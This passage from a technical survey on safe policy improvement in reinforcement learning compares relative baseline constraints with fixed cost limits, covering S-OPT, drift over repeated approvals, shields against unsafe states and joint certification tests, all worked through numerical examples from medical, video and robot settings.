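Prinster and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than a certificate with a failure probability because it bounds the average risk over many possible datasets. The bound also includes a term for how much the chosen β can change when one record changes. Even without that term, an average risk of 0.06 could mean a risk of 0.03 on nine datasets out of ten and 0.33 on the tenth.

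### What the designer gains

A relative constraint with a slack of zero or more always has a solution, because the baseline itself satisfies it, and no limit has to be set in advance. The designer can therefore return the baseline without any evidence about its cost, and can make an error only by returning a different policy.

The baseline also protects against mistakes in the goal. A user who weights the objectives wrongly may get a useless policy, but if the certificate holds, no listed objective can end up worse than its baseline level by more than the slack. Satija and colleagues point out that users can then experiment with different weights without putting individual objectives at risk.

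The sepsis experiment includes a plausible mistake of this kind. A hospital that wants to avoid unfamiliar treatments might put all the weight on that objective. The table gives the estimated results.

| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| S-OPT | 76.07 | 0.07 |

The unconstrained learner almost eliminates rare treatments but lowers estimated survival. S-OPT, the multi-objective bootstrapping method, eliminates nearly as many without lowering estimated survival. The earlier cautions about these estimates still apply.

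The protection covers only the objectives on the user's list, so no constraint prevents an unrecorded side effect from becoming more common. Staying close to the baseline limits the increase, but often not by much. When a candidate receives 23 percent of patients, the rate of such a side effect can rise by up to 23 percentage points.

### An unacceptable cost can persist

The new policy may inherit a cost that the organisation should not accept, which is why Galesloot and colleagues object to the word "safe" in safe policy improvement. Copying the baseline can preserve harm in the states where the baseline behaves worst. Suppose a state has 1,000 records, and the baseline took a harmful action in 990 of them and a safer one in 10. If an action needs 20 records before the new policy can change its probability, the safer action stays at 1 percent. The other 99 percent can go only to actions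 that meet the threshold, and here the harmful action is the only one.

One defense of the relative standard is that the organisation is already causing this harm, so neither rejecting an uncertified candidate nor adopting a certified policy with no slack adds to it. The designer can also require an improvement by setting a negative slack. But this defense is weaker when the organisation could stop using the baseline, or when it plans to use the new policy more widely. A hospital that extends a policy from one ward to ten may cause ten times as much harm even if the rate of harm stays the same.

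Under a fixed limit, the fallback has to meet the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a fallback for robots that learn while acting. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows a cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

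If the cost limit is 5 and the robot has incurred a cost of 2 so far, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5, but not one with an estimate of 3.2. Unlike a zero-slack constraint, this fallback lets the robot use what remains below the limit. On a real remote-controlled car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning.

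Wendl and colleagues must assume that the cautious policy meets the limit in every environment they consider plausible. If its expected cost were 6 against a limit of 5, switching to it would not keep the robot within the limit. Prinster and colleagues make the same kind of assumption, and the formula for mixing by episode requires U_b to be below d. A baseline therefore needs a certificate to serve as a fallback under a fixed limit, but not under a relative constraint.

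### Headroom that goes unused

A relative constraint can also be too strict. In the S-OPT example with three kinds of video, the service might accept 0.06 complaints per visit, but S-OPT keeps the estimated rate at the baseline's 0.0275. The table shows how many completed videos the service gives up if the logged averages are the true rates.

| Policy | Completed videos per visit | Complaints per visit |
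|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.646 | 0.0275 |
| S-OPT | 0.656 | 0.0275 |
| Best policy with no more complaints than the baseline | 0.748 | 0.0275 |
| Best policy under a limit of 0.06 | 0.800 | 0.0600 |

The relative standard accounts for about 5 of the 14 percentage points between S-OPT and the best policy under the limit. The other 9 come from limited evidence, which a fixed limit would not remedy. The best policy with no more complaints than the baseline would show live broadcasts in 65 percent of visits, but the logs contain only 500 broadcasts, so S-OPT's budget for changes keeps them at 11 percent.

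A designer who knows the limit can recover the headroom by setting the slack to d − U_b. This removes most of the objection, but it requires knowing the limit and the baseline's cost, which the relative constraint was meant to avoid.

Raising the slack parameter ε does not have this effect in S-OPT. It allows for more model error, but the advantage constraints still prohibit any estimated loss. The designer would also have to let each of these constraints fall short by κ, which adds at most κ/(1 − γ) to the total slack. In the example, a κ of 0.0045 complaints per visit would be enough to permit the policy that S-OPT's budget alone produced, with 0.668 completed videos per visit.

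### Many objectives

The more objectives a relative constraint covers, the more often the baseline is the only acceptable policy. Satija and colleagues extended their grid task to include many kinds of pits, each with its own cost, and ran it on ten random grids. With up to 17 objectives (16 kinds of pits and one goal), S-OPT could still improve on the baseline while keeping failures below δ. With more objectives, both S-OPT and the importance-sampling method mostly stayed with the baseline.

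For the importance-sampling method, this is partly because the objectives share δ. With δ = 0.1, going from 2 objectives to 17 widens each margin by about 50 percent, and the candidate has to pass 17 tests instead of 2.

S-OPT also has a geometric difficulty. An agent on the grid has four actions whose probabilities sum to one, so its policy in a given state can change in only three independent directions. Each objective rules out half of the possible changes. If the directions that improve 17 objectives were independent and random, only about one state in 500 would have a change that worsened none of them. This is only a rough illustration, because real objectives often overlap. For example, a shorter route may avoid several kinds of pits.

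Zero slack makes the problem much worse because the baseline then meets every constraint exactly, so even a tiny change can violate one. A little slack on each objective allows small changes in every direction. Fixed limits do the same when every objective has positive headroom. The designer can also combine closely related harms into one cost, although a fall in one harm could then mask a rise in another.

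### Drift over repeated rounds

Small losses can accumulate when each certified policy becomes the next baseline. With a slack of 0.002 per round, a cost of 5 percent can rise to 7 percent in ten rounds. The failure probabilities also add up. Under Thomas's corrected bound, ten rounds at δ = 0.05 can have a total failure probability as high as 0.5.

Limiting the total failure probability takes relatively little extra data. To keep it at 0.05 over ten rounds, the designer can use 0.005 in each. In the earlier example where the policies differ in a tenth of cases, this raises the number of cases per round from 3,400 to about 8,300. Dividing the slack takes far more data. To keep the total rise below 0.002, each round could allow only 0.0002, which would take about 340,000 cases per round even at the original δ.

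Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software that a manufacturer updates repeatedly. An update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity (the share of sick people classified correctly) or specificity (the share of healthy people classified correctly) and lowers neither by more than 5 percentage points.

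In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of these measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so testing only against the latest version let both decline substantially.

Always testing against the first version sets a floor, but it does not protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. Testing against the first version did about as badly as approving every update. Testing against the latest version gave the best average performance, partly because it used a less strict significance level than the methods with formal error control.

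Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update against every version approved so far. The table shows the cost each rule would allow a policy after ten rounds with a slack of 0.002, assuming all the certificates hold. In the last column, the first round lowers the cost from 5 to 4 percent.

| Tested against | Highest possible cost | Highest possible cost after the early improvement |
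|---|---|---|
| The latest policy | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| The first baseline | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Every approved policy | 5.2% | 4.2% |

The additional comparisons do not require a smaller δ for each test. Feng and colleagues' procedure tests the update against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad update only if that update wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most δ however many comparisons follow.

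Repeated rounds still use up the error budget, so the procedure limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, to 0.2 over 15 rounds in the simulations. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run out and approvals would become very rare. A second version adds to the budget whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark.

### Comparing with a policy no longer in use

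A policy can be hard to compare with its earlier versions because it determines which outcomes the organisation observes, so the latest logs may contain no information about the first baseline. Software that only makes predictions is easy to compare, because the developer can run every version on the same new patients.

In the 10,000-case example, where the two policies differ, the first baseline chose each of two actions half the time, and the candidate always takes one of them. Once the candidate is in use, the new logs for those cases no longer include the other action, so reweighting them cannot recover the first baseline's cost. If the candidate still took that action occasionally, the designer could reweight the new logs to estimate the costs of both the first baseline and the next candidate, but the weights might be large.

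The designer can instead keep the first baseline's logs and test every candidate on them. This preserves the paired comparison, but later candidates tend to differ more from the first baseline. If a candidate differs from it in half of all cases rather than a tenth, certifying a rise of at most 0.002 takes about 16,900 old cases rather than 3,400. The old logs also stop growing and may no longer describe current conditions, and repeated tests on them can lead the search toward policies that pass by chance.

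Running the first baseline on a small share of new cases keeps the comparison current, but it takes many cases. If the baseline's cost is 5 percent, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points at one-sided 95 percent confidence takes about 32,000 baseline cases. If the baseline handles 5 percent of the traffic, the organisation needs about 640,000 cases in total, and more to allow for uncertainty about the candidate.

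Thomas and colleagues avoid this by comparing each candidate with a fixed number, the first policy's estimated performance. Their repeated algorithm, Daedalus, keeps a list of the policies that have passed and always runs the one with the highest predicted performance. This makes a return to a worse policy less likely, but the test only checks candidates against the original fixed number. The test also has to bound each candidate's return, and estimates of that return are often noisier than estimates of a paired difference.

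After adding a policy to the list, Daedalus discards its test data and collects new data. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps the old test data, because the growing dataset gives much tighter bounds. In this variant, earlier test results influence which policies the algorithm proposes later, so its estimates may be biased and the proof no longer applies after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expect the bias to be small.

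### Baselines that are unknown, mixed or changing

The baseline may also be unclear from the start. Doctors do not record the probability with which they would have chosen each treatment. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action occurs in each state:

π̂_b(a | x) = N(x, a) / N(x).

Their theorem bounds the loss relative to the true baseline in two parts: the new policy's loss relative to the estimated baseline, and the estimated baseline's loss relative to the true one. The second part adds little to the slack when there are many logged series (see the section on estimated models). In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly compared with knowing the baseline. The proof for the first part is less rigorous because it treats the estimated baseline as if it had produced the logs, although the estimate depends on those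 logs.

The copied fallback can still be poor in individual states. In a state with three records of the same action, the estimate gives that action a probability of 1, even if the true probability is 0.6. In a state with no records, it gives every action the same probability, so a policy that copies it there acts at random. The added slack reflects how rarely the baseline reaches such states, but a random dose of a drug may be unacceptable even if it is rare.

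A more serious problem occurs when the baseline uses information that the logs omit. Suppose half of the patients in a recorded state are severely ill. Doctors can see which ones and give a drug only to them, and nobody comes to harm. The logs show only that half of the patients received the drug, so a policy that copies this frequency gives it to a random half. If severely ill patients come to harm 20 percent of the time without the drug, and the other patients come to harm 10 percent of the time with it, the copied policy harms 7.5 percent of all patients.

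The designer can't detect this problem from the logs, because they contain no harm after either action. Satija and colleagues mention such hidden influences as a risk in their sepsis data. Returning the decision to the doctors avoids the problem, and so does a mixture by episode that leaves some patients entirely in their care. Neither requires the designer to know the doctors' action probabilities, although computing a certificate from reweighted logs would. Copying the doctors' behavior and mixing by action both replace the doctors with an estimate of what they do.

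Logs may also come from several policies. If the designer knows which policy produced each series of decisions, they can compute the importance weights from that policy's probabilities, as Thomas and colleagues do. Satija and colleagues assume a single known baseline and leave logs from several unknown policies to future research.

Even with complete labels, the designer has to choose the baseline policy. Suppose half of the logs come from the policy now in use, with a cost of 3 percent, and half from an abandoned one with a cost of 7 percent. A candidate with a cost of 4.8 percent would improve on the logged average of 5 percent but cause 60 percent more harm than the current policy. The baseline should be the policy that the organisation would keep if it rejected the candidate.

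The baseline policy may change over time. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because conditions change. If a candidate is certified as no worse than one day's version, it may still be worse than the version in use a month later. A saved copy of the old version can serve as a stable standard, but it may perform worse as conditions move away from those it was trained under.

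How much this matters depends on whether the ranking of the policies changes. If complaints double for every kind of video, the policy with fewer complaints still has fewer, though the difference also doubles and may exceed the slack. Feng and colleagues show that tests can allow for changing conditions by combining results from separate periods, as long as the same updates remain acceptable throughout. If which updates are acceptable changes often, past data are little help in predicting which version will be better next, and they advise against relying on their procedures without first checking that the comparisons are reasonably stable.

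## Imposing a fixed limit and a baseline guarantee together

Baseline bootstrapping compares the new policy only with a baseline assumed to be safe, and sets no fixed limit. Galesloot and colleagues add one with a *shield*, a rule that removes the actions that look too risky in each state. Bootstrapping then improves the policy using the remaining actions.

The method aims to keep the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed limit and reward above a minimum set relative to the baseline. It does not place both limits on the same cost.

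### Building the shield

The designer supplies the logs, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and the graph of possible transitions (which states can follow each action). The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each possible transition, it estimates the probability from the counts and adds a margin in both directions:

   η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N(x, a) ),

   where δ_T is the shield's failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. This gives an *interval model*, the set of all environments whose transition probabilities lie within these intervals.
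2. It applies the rule "avoid unsafe states until a target is reached". For each state and action, it computes the probability of satisfying the rule in the worst environment in the set, assuming the safest available actions afterward:

   Q(x, a) = min over P of Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′), and V(x) = max over a of Q(x, a),

   with V equal to 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones.
3. It removes every action for which Q(x, a) is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.
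4. It removes the same actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions.
5. It runs baseline bootstrapping with this shielded baseline in place of the original one.

The shield is strictest when data are scarce, because fewer records give wider intervals. Suppose an environment has 50 states, four actions in each state, and four possible next states for each action, for a total of 800 transitions. With a failure probability of 0.1, the margin is 0.22 after 100 visits to a state-action pair and 0.07 after 1,000. An action that leads to a target 95 percent of the time and to a trap 5 percent of the time would need about 215 visits to pass the shield at θ = 0.2.

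### What the shield guarantees

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, every action the shield allows is θ-safe in the true environment, meaning that the policy can still continue in some way that satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − θ. But the policy does not have to continue that way, and the threshold does not account for risk the policy has already taken.

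Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions, and at each one it can take a shortcut with a 4 percent risk of collision or a detour with none. With θ = 0.05, the shield allows every shortcut because each one, followed only by detours, carries a 4 percent risk. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts collides in about 34 percent of its trips. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar example in their survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They accept this weakness because methods that count past risk tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

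The guarantee also depends on the designer's graph. If the graph omits a transition that can happen, the model gives that transition a probability of zero, and the shield may allow a dangerous action. The designer cannot establish from logs alone that a transition is impossible.

The threshold does not hold in states where no action passes, which may be common with small logs. In those states, a fallback rule allows the safest action and any others within distance κ of it.

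### When the baseline uses a blocked action

If the shield blocks none of the baseline's actions, the shielded baseline is the same as the original and the comparison is unchanged. Otherwise, the shield also changes the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the shield blocks the shortcut at one junction because it is too risky.

| Road | Reward | Baseline | Shielded baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.70 | 0 |
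| Main road | 8 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Back road | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expected reward | | 8.8 | 5.3 |

A new policy can match the shielded baseline and still earn 3.5 less than the original baseline. The risk limit accounts for only 0.8 of this loss, because a robot that always took the main road would earn 8. The rest comes from dividing the shortcut's probability equally among the other routes, so the robot takes the back road much more often than before.

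Bootstrapping can make this loss permanent. The back road is the action with the fewest records, and if it has too few to allow a change, the new policy has to keep its probability at 0.45. Without the shield, the new policy would have kept that probability at 0.10.

The theory behind bootstrapping also assumes that the baseline produced the logs, but the shielded baseline did not produce them. Galesloot and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best permitted policy in the estimated shielded model, but they do not derive a slack for the shielded comparison in the true environment. A designer who cares about the original baseline should therefore compare the final policy directly with that baseline, for example with a paired estimate from reweighted logs.

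### Experiments on four tasks

Galesloot and colleagues tested bootstrapping and DUIPI, the variance-based method described earlier, with and without a shield.

| Task | States | Danger | Tolerated risk θ | Random share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | Five traps | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken (a boat near a waterfall) | 26 | The waterfall | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake (a slippery grid) | 64 | Holes | 0.2 | 50% |
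| Pacman (a small maze) | 117,649 | Two ghosts | 0.01 | 50% |

The experiments used logs of different sizes, measured in single steps for Wet Chicken and in whole episodes for the other tasks. Each experiment was run 1,000 times, with new logs each time, and the reported results are the average return over all runs and over the ten worst runs.

On small logs, the shield generally improved both measures, and the worst runs gained most. At every log size in Pacman, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than a typical unshielded run. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar returns.

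Shielding also had a drawback on Frozen Lake, where the policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The rule includes a target, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that a shield cannot force an agent to reach it.

On some tasks, the shielded baseline got worse as the logs grew. The threshold θ stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so riskier actions began to pass. In the example with 800 transitions, an action with a true risk of 15 percent would fail at first and pass after about 1,900 visits. A designer who chooses θ because it works well on small logs may get a riskier policy from larger ones.

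These tasks favor shielding in two ways. At least half of each baseline's behavior is random, so removing dangerous actions is an easy improvement. Avoiding unsafe states also raises the return, because those states carry negative rewards. If harm were separate from reward, as it is for the video service, the same shield could lower the return.

Galesloot and colleagues judge safety in their experiments by the return instead of testing the limit θ itself. A negative return shows that a policy sometimes reaches unsafe states, but a positive return does not show that the policy stays below θ. In Wet Chicken, the boat satisfies the rule once it reaches the edge of the waterfall, so a later fall does not count as a violation.

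*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, does measure risk, using a similar shield while an agent learns by acting. On an aircraft task with θ = 0.05, the final policies were unsafe in about 8 percent of episodes. The shield mostly used the fallback rule with κ, because few actions passed the threshold. It also kept the agent on a familiar route, since less explored states had wider intervals and looked more dangerous. Logs from a single baseline could cause the same problem, by making the baseline's usual actions look safer than better alternatives that it rarely took.

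### Risk in each state and total risk

To limit total risk, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this with a budget. The agent's starting budget is the total tolerated probability of harm. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. Unsafe states always get a budget of 1.

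If the robot starts with a risk budget of 0.10, a shortcut with a 4 percent risk leaves (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625 for the rest of the trip. A second shortcut leaves 0.023. The robot can then take a third with a probability of at most 59 percent, and after that it must take only detours. If it uses the full 59 percent, its total risk is exactly 10 percent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the limit from the starting state, at the interval model's confidence level. Their method also handles unknown graphs if the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. In their tests, a simulator supplied from 10 to 20,000 samples for every state and action, covering them much more evenly than a baseline's logs usually do. On one task, the smallest samples were too small to build a shield that met the limit.

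Even a shield with a perfect model has to block some acceptable policies. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a fork that leads to either of two states. In each state, one action always causes harm and another avoids it. If both states are equally likely and the limit on the probability of harm is 50 percent, a policy may take the harmful action in one of them but not in both. The shield has access only to the state the agent has reached, so it cannot determine whether the policy would also have caused harm in the other.

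A designer working from logs does not have this difficulty, because the whole candidate policy is available before anyone uses it. The interval model can give the candidate's own worst-case risk if the designer replaces the safest later actions with the ones the candidate would take:

V_π(x) = Σ π(a | x) · min over P of Σ P(x′ | x, a) V_π(x′).

The candidate passes if 1 − V_π in the starting state is at most the limit. If the true environment lies within the intervals, the bound 1 − V_π holds for every policy at once, so the designer can check many candidates without increasing the failure probability. The bound can be loose because it assumes the worst transition probabilities at every step.

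This remains a limit on the probability of harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular alternatives. The two limits are equivalent if each harm costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. If episodes continue after a harm, and each step in a pit costs 1, a policy that enters a pit in 4 percent of episodes and stays for ten steps has a 4 percent chance of harm but an expected total cost of 0.4.

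If the expected cost is at most 0.05 unsafe steps, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 5 percent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for discounted costs, with an error that shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The reverse does not hold, as the pit example shows.

A threshold on each action can also be stricter than a limit on total cost. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. Under a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy chooses each action half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. If a shield blocks the costly action, the policy earns nothing.

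### A joint test of the finished policy

When both constraints apply to the same cost, a designer can impose them without a shield by testing the finished candidate twice. Let U_Δ be an upper confidence bound on its increase in cost over the baseline, and U_C an upper bound on its cost. The candidate passes if

U_Δ ≤ ζ and U_C ≤ d.

If one candidate is chosen before the test, each bound can use the full δ. A candidate that violates either constraint can pass only if the test for that constraint makes an error, which happens with probability at most δ. The importance-sampling test of Satija and colleagues already handles several constraints, so it could include both conditions.

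An interval for the baseline's cost, from L_b to U_b, may be enough to show that one constraint implies the other, which makes the implied constraint redundant. The fixed limit is redundant if U_b + ζ ≤ d, and the relative constraint is redundant if L_b + ζ ≥ d. Otherwise the designer needs both tests. A designer who drops a test must include the chance that the interval is wrong in the total failure probability.

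In the 10,000-case example, the baseline and the candidate both have a cost of 5 percent. With a slack of 0.2 percentage points and estimates that are exactly right, U_Δ is 0.12 points and U_C is 5.38 percent.

| Fixed limit | Relative test | Fixed test | Redundant constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | Pass | Pass | Fixed |
| 5.3% | Pass | Fail | Fixed |
| 5.1% | Pass | Fail | Relative |
| 4.9% | Pass | Fail, correctly | Relative |

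Dropping a redundant test matters most when the fixed limit is 5.3 percent. The candidate meets both constraints, but the joint test rejects it because the estimate of its cost is too noisy. A monitoring record of a million cases would put U_b, the upper bound on the baseline's cost, at about 5.04 percent. Adding the slack of 0.2 points gives 5.24 percent, which is below the limit, so the relative test alone would be enough. The candidate would still pass that test with half of δ reserved for the bound on the baseline, because U_Δ would rise only to 0.14 points, which is less than the slack.

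A fixed limit and a baseline guarantee cannot replace each other when they apply to different quantities. In shielded policy improvement, a policy can earn more reward than the baseline and still be too dangerous, or be safe but earn much less. The designer therefore needs both an upper bound on harm and a lower bound on the change in reward, however far the baseline's harm is below the limit.
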